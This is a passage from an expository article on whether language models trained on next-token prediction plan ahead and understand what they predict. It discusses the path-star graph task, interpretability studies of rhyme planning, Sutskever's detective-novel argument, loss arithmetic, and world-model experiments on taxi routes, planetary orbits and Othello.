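| Plan written by the model | 2.04 |
| Same further training, no plan | 1.44 |

The first result suggests that a plan can steer the audio, but in that case the form came from an existing piece. The model did better with its own plans than the version without plans did. However, a text prompt doesn't determine one correct structure, so low similarity need not mean bad form.

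### What listeners hear in full songs

Songs from current generators can sound well organised to listeners. In *SongSculpt*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked listeners to rate the clarity of song structure from 1 to 5. Suno V5.5, a commercial system, scored 4.22, and three open systems, SongSculpt, LeVo 2 and YuE, scored 4.01, 3.83 and 3.05. The comparison included no human songs, so these ratings can't show how close the generated songs are to human songs in form.

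In SongSculpt, much of the form comes from outside the song model. A separate language model turns the user's request into a plan for each section. The song model receives the relevant part of the plan and the lyrics just before it generates that section, so it doesn't have to infer from the preceding audio alone that a chorus should come next.

An automatic structure score rose from 5.83 without the plan to 6.04 with it. It rose again to 6.66 after preference tuning, which trains a model towards the better of two versions of a song, section or transition. The second gain is about three times as large as the first, but it is hard to interpret because the same benchmark was one of the measures used to choose the better versions, so tuning partly trained the model to score well on it.

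Suno's high score leaves the question about next-token prediction open, because the company has not published how it trains its models. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), listeners preferred Suno's music to a reference collection of existing recordings by a considerable margin, but this does not show that its form is good. Dai and colleagues point to earlier research in which people still liked pieces after substantial rearrangement, so a listener may enjoy a song without noticing that its form is weak. One participant in *ComposeOn Academy* (2025) said that Suno's music "lacks structure and sounds like randomly assembled pieces", though this was a small study of a competing tool, and it tested an earlier version of Suno than the one that scored 4.22.

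## Whether a next-token predictor plans ahead

Wolfram describes ChatGPT as adding one word at a time, and in a 2023 video talk he said that it chooses each word without a "global plan" for the rest of the text. Bill Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna, quoted and disputed this remark in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* (2023). Benzon had been studying ChatGPT stories with five parts: an opening situation, a disturbance, a plan, its execution and a celebration. He argued that this whole trajectory is in place when the story begins and affects the choice of every word.

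Benzon compares this to a jazz solo. When he improvises on "A Night in Tunisia", he doesn't know which notes are coming, but he often knows when the solo will end, because convention sets the number of choruses before he starts. Both that knowledge and what he has already played influence his choice of notes.

The two descriptions are partly compatible, because a model that writes one token at a time can still compute information about later tokens. ChatGPT uses all of its 175 billion weights to produce each token, and nothing limits that calculation to the token it is about to write. A transformer also keeps the internal states it computed at earlier tokens, so later steps can use them. Benzon later accepted that generation is purely next-token prediction, but suggested that each step in effect reassembles the plan.

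A model's writing a story in five parts is weak evidence that it planned the story. It could recognise from the text which part it has reached and continue with whatever usually comes next, without computing anything about the ending. The plans it could have are also limited because its internal states depend only on the text so far. It can't, for example, pick a murderer at random in chapter one and store the name without writing it. To show planning, an experiment has to find that the model computes something about a later token before writing the earlier ones, and that this computation affects what it writes.

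### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning to look ahead, even when looking ahead is easy. Their path-star task uses a graph of numbered nodes joined by one-way edges. Several arms, each a single line of nodes, lead out from a central start node. The model receives all the edges in random order, then the start node and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. It must write out the path from start to goal.

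Suppose a graph has five arms, and every path has five nodes, including the start. The start is 7, the goal is 31 and the correct path is 7, 52, 18, 90, 31. Five edges lead away from node 7, and nothing about them shows which arm ends at 31. Working backwards is much simpler because only one edge leads into each node on the path after the start, so the model can trace the path from 31 to 90, then to 18, then to 52. These three lookups identify 52 as the right first step, but the model has to do them before it writes anything after the start node.

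Teacher forcing makes most of this work unnecessary during training. When the model predicts 18, its input already contains the correct 52, so it only needs to find the edge that starts at 52 and copy the other end. It can predict 90 and 31 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

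Only the first choice, 52, remains difficult. Training on that token could in principle lead the model to work backwards, but the loss doesn't fall until all three lookups are right. If one is wrong, the result is an arbitrary node. If each step had ten possible operations, only one of the 1,000 combinations would improve the prediction. The loss on the later nodes could have rewarded the lookups one at a time, but the model already predicts those nodes by copying.

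Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models (a small transformer, GPT-2 Large and the recurrent network Mamba) on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with five arms, 19 to 20% of the generated paths were correct, which is what guessing an arm would give. With two arms, about 49% were correct. When the researchers supplied the first node of a random arm, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

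The score under teacher forcing looks much better. With five arms, a model gets the start node right because the question contains it, the first choice right 20% of the time, and the other three nodes right every time:

$$\frac{1+0.2+1+1+1}{5} = 84\%.$$

Without the start node, the figure is 80%. But only 20% of the paths that the model generates are correct.

As with the coin flips, the failure is hard to see in the average log loss. A model that gives each of the five arms an equal probability has a loss of 2.32 bits on the first choice and almost none elsewhere, or 0.46 bits per node. Because the goal fully determines the path, a perfect predictor would avoid all of this excess loss, but training doesn't produce one.

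The model makes the mistake at the first step, so the mistake also differs from errors that compound over a long text. A model that receives the correct first node rarely goes wrong afterwards, even on paths of 40 nodes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that novels cause the same difficulty. In their example, Bob turns against his friend Alex, and it later emerges that Bob was a double agent who failed on purpose. The author had to choose the secret before writing the betrayal. During training, the model's input already contains the betrayal and the start of Bob's confession when it predicts the explanation, so it can infer the explanation from them. They conjecture that such a model would learn to write arbitrary betrayals and then invent contrived reasons for them. They did not test this on stories, and they acknowledge that they did not test very large models on the graphs.

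### Predicting several tokens at once

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two remedies on the graphs with five arms. The first, teacherless training, replaces every earlier node of the answer with a meaningless placeholder, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This should help if the correct earlier nodes cause the problem. The second has the model write the path backwards, so that each step needs only one lookup.

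| Training method | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Path written backwards | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Teacherless training | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |

The backward result shows that these networks can learn the necessary lookups. In teacherless training, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first and the first choice last, as it would if each node helped it find the one before. The small transformer and Mamba, which had not been pretrained on text, could not learn the task with teacherless training.

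Multi-token prediction applies a similar idea to ordinary sequences. At each position the model predicts the next $k$ tokens, and training adds up the losses:

$$L_k = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log q_j(x_{i+j}\mid x_{\le i}).$$

With $k=4$, a model at node 7 has to predict 52, 18, 90 and 31 before it sees any of them. Node 31 is the goal, finding 90 takes one lookup, and finding 18 takes two, so the loss rewards each stage of working backwards. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction solves star graphs on which next-token prediction fails.

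Other results are less favourable to multi-token prediction. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that it did not solve every shape of path-star graph and made models worse at predicting the next token. The paper's own method, which also trains a model to predict its next internal state, solved close to 100% of graphs of every shape. Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, argue that existing methods either have a limited horizon or accumulate errors when they predict internal states several steps ahead. A model that predicts four tokens at once is trained directly to anticipate a rhyme within those tokens, but not a plot twist in a later chapter.

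Models can also solve the task by generating tokens in a different order. Diffusion language models start with hidden tokens and fill them in gradually, not necessarily from left to right. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), several of these models were nearly perfect on graphs with five arms, while a next-token model did no better than guessing.

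### Ordinary training with easier examples

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) confirmed that small transformers fail under ordinary training, even on a graph with two arms and nine nodes. He also found several changes to the training examples that made the task learnable without a new kind of model.

One of them is to vary the goal, so that in some examples it is a node partway along an arm instead of the last one. If the goal comes directly after the start, the model only has to copy it. If it is one node further on, the first choice takes one lookup, and each further node adds another, up to the full path. Each extra lookup the model learns now lowers the loss on the first choice, even though training still uses teacher forcing and the copying shortcut is still available. Training on paths of different lengths helped for the same reason.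 So did hiding some of the earlier nodes, which forces the model to follow several edges at once.

Frydenlund also questions whether choosing an arm is the difficult part. In one experiment, the model had to list the first and last node of every arm before writing the path. It learned to find and sort the first nodes, but it usually could not trace an arm from a given first node to its last, even though this requires no choice. Only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. He concludes that the difficulty is reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges, and that any inference from the task to story writing is unfounded or extremely limited.

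His results refute the claim that next-token training cannot teach a model to look ahead, but they give less reason to think it can teach a model to plan a long plot. None of his methods scaled to larger graphs, and varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions close to the original ones. The successful methods also depended on suitable easy examples. Ordinary text may supply these, because it contains everything from an article that has to fit the next noun to a clue that matters 200 pages later. But the jumps in difficulty between these cases may be too large for the easy ones to help with the hard ones.

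### Information stored for later tokens

Next-token training also rewards more than the next token, because a transformer's later steps can read its earlier internal states. Training therefore adjusts the computation at one position partly to improve predictions further on. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, the total adjustment follows

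$$\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j=i$ reward the model for predicting the next token. Those with $j>i$ reward it for leaving useful information for later predictions.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much those later terms matter. They distinguish two reasons an internal state might contain information about the future. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even though it is useless for the current prediction. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what the current prediction needs, and this happens to help later as well. To separate the two, they trained some models without the terms for $j>i$. This method, which they call myopic training, removes any reward for pre-caching.

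The first experiment used an artificial task that favours preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number and usually has to return it, but sometimes it must return the sum of a sine function applied to each of the previous ten numbers. Computing one sine at each position and storing it is much easier than computing ten at once. Even when the sum was required at only 1% of positions, so that about 90% of the stored values were never used, the ordinary model learned to store them. Its error was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

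On real text, preparation mattered much less. Models with the smallest GPT-2's architecture had a loss of 3.28 nats per token with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier context. Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But the training passages were only 64 tokens long, so these experiments can't show whether a model prepares for tokens further ahead than that.

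*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation in Gemma 2. The paper describes a simple predictor trained to read upcoming tokens from the model's internal state. The parts of the state that training had shaped mainly for later positions contributed less to this predictor than the parts that served the current token. Reading a future word from a model's internal state therefore doesn't by itself show that the model planned it.

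Planning requires a model to store information about a later word, and that information must change the words leading up to it. Pre-caching isn't necessarily planning, because a model can store a sine for later use without having determined any of its later output.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Researchers at Anthropic reported evidence of this kind in 2025, from a study of how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes rhyming couplets. In the main example, which Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) discuss in *What's the plan?*, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could have identified candidate rhymes first and written the line to end with one of them.

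The researchers used a transcoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a set of features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and ideally each corresponds to a single concept. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

They then changed these features to see whether the model used them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, since the original comparison with "like" no longer fitted. Jacopin (2026) reports in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the researchers also injected a new word into 25 poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. When they tried to change the final word by intervening at different positions, only interventions at the line break had any effect.

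This is strong evidence that the model looked ahead in these examples, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The transcoder may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

The two active candidates also suggest that a next-token predictor's plan can be a set of likely endings, some of which later words rule out, rather than a fixed decision. If half of all such couplets ended in "rabbit" and half in "habit", a perfect predictor would keep both possibilities open at the line break, and the words it then drew at random would determine the ending.

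### Tests on open models

Most researchers can't examine Claude's internal states, so later studies looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but this needn't affect "is", which would come next anyway.

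In their simplest test, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with a job title, so it has to write "an" before "accountant". They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest consistently chose "an" when it was right. The two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Suppressing such features made the model worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them corrected many of its mistakes. These results meet both conditions, although the planned word is only two tokens away.

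In couplets, the same models showed little backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features controlled the rhyme. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. With the new features active, a model was as likely to produce the new rhyme at the end of its original second line as at the end of the one it wrote after the replacement.

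Instead, features that track the end of a line became active near the end of the second line, and the model then retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line. The model resembles Benzon's soloist in that it tracks when the line will end without having chosen the words. In a minority of couplets, the largest model seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Maar and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between a model's internal states after lines with one rhyme and after lines with another, then added this difference at one token near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme and some of the words before it. For example, Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards rhymes with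 "light".

Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the final rhyme word, and had each model complete what remained. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the lines led towards it to some extent. They call implicit planning universal and find it in models with 1 billion parameters or more. The method also worked on most versions of the models without instruction tuning, so the planning isn't just a product of later training.

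The position of the change affects how to interpret this result. Changing the state at the last word of the first line may change only the sound that the model looks up later, much as replacing the word itself would. An effect from changing the state at the line break is better evidence that the model has already prepared the rhyme by that point.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a simple predictor could identify the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with the one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect, although replacing the state at the last word of the first line in the same way worked well. These two models had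 information about the rhyme at the line break but did not rely on it there.

The result for Gemma 3 27B is the best evidence of planning from an open model in 2026, but it comes from only five pairs of couplets. The effect ranged from 40 to 90% across pairs. Size alone can't explain the difference between Gemma and the Llama model, since the Llama model is more than twice as large.

Jacopin's experiments are the strongest evidence against planning. He tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected a rhyme word's features at the line break, the model wrote that word first on the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end of the line stayed the same.

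Jacopin might have tested the wrong features, so he also replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. If the plan were stored only at the line break, the rhyme should have changed much more often. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies, not as a refutation, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is a much larger model.

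### How far ahead the plans reach

The longest plans in these experiments cover about one line of verse. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B prepared a rhyme at the line break, and in Ma and Rui's couplets the rhyme came about eight tokens later on average. Qwen3 14B planned a noun two tokens ahead and occasionally a short phrase. Maar and colleagues' results suggest that weaker preparation for a rhyme is common in other models, but the failures at the line break show that many of them get the rhyme from the previous line instead of planning it at the line break.

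How far ahead a model plans seems to depend on what the task requires. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on strings from an artificial grammar mainly computed information about the next few tokens. On a path-finding task, models trained with ordinary next-token prediction computed much more information about distant tokens. In general text, Ma and Rui's simple predictors identified a token eight places ahead no better than guesses based on word frequencies. Such predictors might miss a complicated representation, but the result suggests that models don't routinely settle on particular words that far in advance.

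Rhyme is also unusually easy to plan. The first line fixes the sound, the verse form shows roughly where it has to come, and a single word completes the plan. The form of a detective novel doesn't determine who committed the murder or when to reveal it. To show that a model plans such a plot, an experiment would have to change the model's representation of the murderer in an early chapter and find that the clues it writes before the reveal also change.

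## What accurate prediction shows about understanding

Predicting the murderer's name is also the best-known example used to argue that good prediction requires understanding. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used it in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever said that a large network that learns to predict the next word in many different texts is "learning a world model". He imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective announces who committed the crime, and the model has to predict the name.

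The argument has four steps:

1. The clues in the novel point to one suspect, but no short passage gives the name away.
2. Across many unfamiliar novels, a model can predict the name reliably only by combining clues from different chapters.
3. Combining the clues correctly requires following the plot.
4. A model that reliably predicts the name has therefore followed the plot.

The weak point is the word "only" in step 2. Suppose there are ten suspects, and a model has learned from other novels that the murderer is usually a respectable character whom the detective clears early on. If this pattern alone gives the right name a probability of 40%, the loss on the name falls from 3.32 bits to 1.32, even though the model hasn't solved the mystery. The training data may also include a review that reveals the ending. A stricter test would change one clue so that it incriminated someone else, and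 check whether the predicted name changed too.

### What the name is worth

Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to a model that predicts the name, and an average score can't show whether a model does. With ten equally likely suspects, a model that predicts the murderer's name with certainty has a loss on that name $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits lower than a model that gives each suspect equal probability. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the difference is only about 0.00003 bits per token.

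Much more mundane improvements can save more bits. A model that raises the probability of the correct token from 90% to 91% at one token in a hundred saves about 16 bits over the novel, nearly five times as many as it would save by solving the murder.

Following the plot should help predict other words too. A character who learned of an affair in chapter four will speak differently in chapter five. If this saved a tenth of a bit at one token in a hundred, the total would be 100 bits, or thirty times the saving on the name. But that averages only 0.001 bits per token, the same as the saving from the rule in the coin-flip example.

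### Branwen and the last fractions of a bit

Branwen (2020), in *The scaling hypothesis*, argues that we should expect such small numbers. A model first learns which letters and words are common, then spelling and grammar, then which subjects go together. These patterns are frequent and easy, so learning them removes most of the avoidable loss. The remaining avoidable loss comes from what the model still gets wrong, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character is alive or dead. To remove the last fractions of a bit, a model would have to get these right too. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* similarly suggests that small reductions in loss, which require more and more computing power, could be disproportionately valuable.

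The last fractions of a bit also include a lot of trivia, though. A model that has memorised a seven-digit telephone number saves 23 bits when the number appears, seven times as much as it would save by working out the murderer. A fall in loss late in training could come from either memorisation or inference.

Even a perfect predictor would not always give true answers. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) argues that such a model, given the opening words "The solution to alignment is:", would not necessarily supply a good way to make AI safe. Its task is to continue the text as the source would, so if most texts with that opening offer a bad solution, the correct prediction is a bad solution. In *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel suggested that next-token prediction could only match human performance. Sutskever disagreed, arguing that predicting well enough means understanding the reality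 that produced the text, and that a model might then extrapolate to what an unusually wise person would write. But no training text contains that person's words, so the training loss does not measure whether the extrapolation is accurate.

A harder question for Branwen is when training reaches the valuable part. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a low enough loss would require intelligence but objects that enthusiasts also need some idea of when a model might get close enough to that loss. The post quotes Branwen, who called the thesis "logically impeccable" but found it unconvincing on its own.

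Michaud, Liu and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory of the timing. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, and that a model learns the most frequently useful pieces first. Suppose predictions use the $k$-th most common piece with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and each piece saves about the same amount of loss whenever it is useful. After a model has learned $n$ pieces, the avoidable loss that remains is proportional to

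$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, halving this loss takes $2^{10}$ (about 1,000) times as many pieces. A skill that matters once per novel could be far down the list.

But rarity may not be the only obstacle. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If one token in a thousand came from detective novels (an invented share), the training data would contain about 150,000 scenes in which a detective names the murderer. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained their models on 200,000 graphs, and the models still never learned the first step of the path, which took several lookups. Solving a murder may take a longer chain of steps than that. Easier examples might help, as they sometimes did in Frydenlund's experiments. Michaud and colleagues' theory ranks skills by frequency and doesn't account for how hard they are to discover.

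The loss curve also doesn't show when a model has acquired a particular skill. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that average loss follows a smooth curve as models grow, while performance on single tasks may rise steadily, level off or get worse. According to Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, Branwen has since written a long essay on why language models lack truly flexible, human-like intelligence.

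### The sceptic's argument

Sceptics often reason from the same numbers to the opposite conclusion:

1. Most of what a language model gains from its context comes from nearby words.
2. A model that ignored distant words could therefore score almost as well, as Sharan and colleagues' bound of $I/L$ implies.
3. So a language model with a good score has learned only local patterns.

The evidence for the first two steps is good, but the conclusion doesn't follow. It confuses what a model could do without with what it actually does. If $S$ is the hypothesis that a model follows plots, Bayes' rule gives the odds after we see its score:

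$$\frac{P(S \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{not } S \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid S)}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{not } S)} \cdot \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)}.$$

The scores of a model that solves every murder and an otherwise identical model that solves none differ by 0.00003 bits per token. Both hypotheses therefore predict nearly the same score, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The score can't show whether a model solves the murders.

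A single bad prediction also affects training more than the average loss suggests. At each token, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the network's raw score for the correct token has size $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gave that token. The size is 0.001 for a token given a probability of 99.9%, and 0.9, or 900 times as much, for a murderer's name given 10%. The many easy tokens therefore do little to obscure the training signal from the name, though the network may still not learn to use the clues.

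Direct evidence also contradicts step 3. Some models choose a rhyme before they write the line that leads to it, and systems built on language models have produced long proofs that a computer has checked. Settling the matter for a particular structure requires an experiment that tests that structure.

### Three senses of understanding

What such an experiment could show depends on what "understanding" means. In a behavioural sense, a system understands a plot if it answers questions about it correctly, including unfamiliar questions and questions asked after a clue has been changed. In a representational sense, it understands the plot if some internal state represents the events and its answers depend on that state. In an experiential sense, it understands the plot if following the story feels like something to it, as it does to a reader who dreads the next chapter.

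Showing understanding in the representational sense takes more than a correct output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence: good behaviour, a state of the world that researchers can decode from the model's activity, and a predictable change in behaviour when they edit the model's representation of that state. Decoding alone is weak evidence because the probe, a small predictor that researchers train to read the model's activity, might compute the state itself.

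Nobody has a full list of the facts a reader should track in a novel, so researchers have started with sequences that come from a small, known world.

### Taxi routes and a street map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each sequence gave the starting point, the destination and a list of directions, such as north, north-east and west. The models never saw a map. One model learned from shortest routes, another from nearly shortest routes (to imitate traffic) and a third from random walks. The map underlying the data had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments.

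All three models did extremely well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their most probable next turns were valid, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. A probe could usually read the taxi's current location from the model's internal state.

Vafa and colleagues explain why valid turns are weak evidence that a model has recovered the rules. A model has recovered them completely if its next-token predictions are valid after every possible sequence, but one whose predictions are nearly always valid may have recovered almost nothing. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players continue until the board is full. A model that has no information about the board and always gives each column a probability of one seventh chooses a valid move in more than 99% of positions.

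They therefore used two tests of whether the model tracks the taxi's state. In the compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different states, and the model should recognize which continuations are valid after one route but not the other. A perfect model scores 1 on both tests. They also introduced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other valid turns chosen at random.

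| Routes in training | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes have about 38 turns on average, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of them would include one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that nearly every detour led to a failure.

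Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Even for the random-walk model, the map contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass above others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

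All of this evidence is behavioural. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later studied the random-walk model's internal state and concluded instead that the model had a largely faithful map and used it. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited that activity to move the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. The model chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they used a random intersection and 0% when they changed nothing.

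The model failed because it sometimes lost track of which intersection it was at. Its internal patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. After many turns, with the destination still far away, the pattern for the current intersection could become so weak that a wrong one replaced it. Such situations were very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct pattern, the share of journeys without an invalid turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the compression test, the model's activity showed the correct shared intersection for both routes, including 94 pairs on which it had failed the test.

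This is another form of the sceptic's mistake, because bad behaviour doesn't prove that a representation is missing. But the result doesn't extend to the other two models. Only 12.7% of intersections met the same standard in the model trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% did in the model trained on nearly shortest routes. The shortest-route model is a clear case of excellent prediction without a faithful map. It also had far less training data than the random-walk model, so the choice of routes may not be the only reason its map was poor.

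### Orbits without gravity

The taxi models needed a map to cope with detours, but their task stayed the same. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could apply what it had learned to a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for unfamiliar solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

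Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

If the model's internal state were organised around masses, distances and velocities, it should learn to predict gravitational force from few examples. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples. They got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

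These results are evidence against understanding in the behavioural sense, if that includes success on a new but closely related task. They are only indirect evidence about the model's internal state, because the model could have a representation that further training can't easily use.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the tokens. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones. The model only partly learned which bins were close together, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to compute gravity.

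Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers to predict exact coordinates, with some noise added to the inputs. When a model was given the last 100 positions, probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal state almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two positions, probes could recover the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The models with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately.

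The better predictor therefore modeled orbits as Kepler did, by their shape. An ellipse is a property of a whole orbit, so in that sense the model did capture long-range structure, but it was less successful at representing the cause of that structure. Similarly, a model of novels could learn that a betrayal usually follows a secret meeting, and predict betrayals well, without representing why characters betray each other.

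### The Othello board

The best evidence that next-token training can produce a representation of the whole sequence comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc from the fifth move may change colour several times before the fiftieth, so the board depends on the whole game so far.

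Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data listed only the names of the squares played, without the board or the rules. On new games, the model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. When they removed all games with one particular opening move, out of four possible, from the training data, the error rate on games with that opening was still only 0.02%.

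A probe could decode the state of each square from the model's activity with an error rate of 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues then edited the activity so that the probe decoded a different colour for one disc, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the model's training.

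This is strong evidence of understanding in the representational sense, and two later studies strengthen it. Li and colleagues' probe was complex enough that it might have worked out some of the board itself. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a much simpler probe reached 99.6% accuracy if it labelled discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black and white. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated how much of the board anyone could guess from which player placed each disc, ignoring every change of colour. Guessing this way gave about 81% accuracy for the "mine" and "yours" labels, well below the 99% Garg reports for the simple probe. For black and white, a simple probe reached only 74%, less than the 80% available by guessing, so its accuracy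 alone would not have been evidence of understanding.

The model doesn't always base its next move on the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Vafa and colleagues found similar evidence in a 2025 study, in which they trained Othello models further to output the board. Even when the board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. On new tasks, the models also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

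The model's knowledge of the rules also isn't perfect. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves, not just how often its first choice is illegal. The total was low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58.

Li and colleagues trained a second model on about 110,000 championship games, and it did much worse, with an illegal first choice 5.17% of the time. In Vafa and colleagues' 2024 tests, this model usually failed to treat two openings that led to the same board as equivalent, and it failed as soon as they replaced some of its moves. The model trained on random games passed both tests. As with the taxis, a model learned more about the rules from random behaviour than from purposeful behaviour, perhaps because random behaviour covers more of what is possible. The championship model also had less than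 a hundredth as many games to learn from. Books are purposeful too, so the Othello result may not apply to them.

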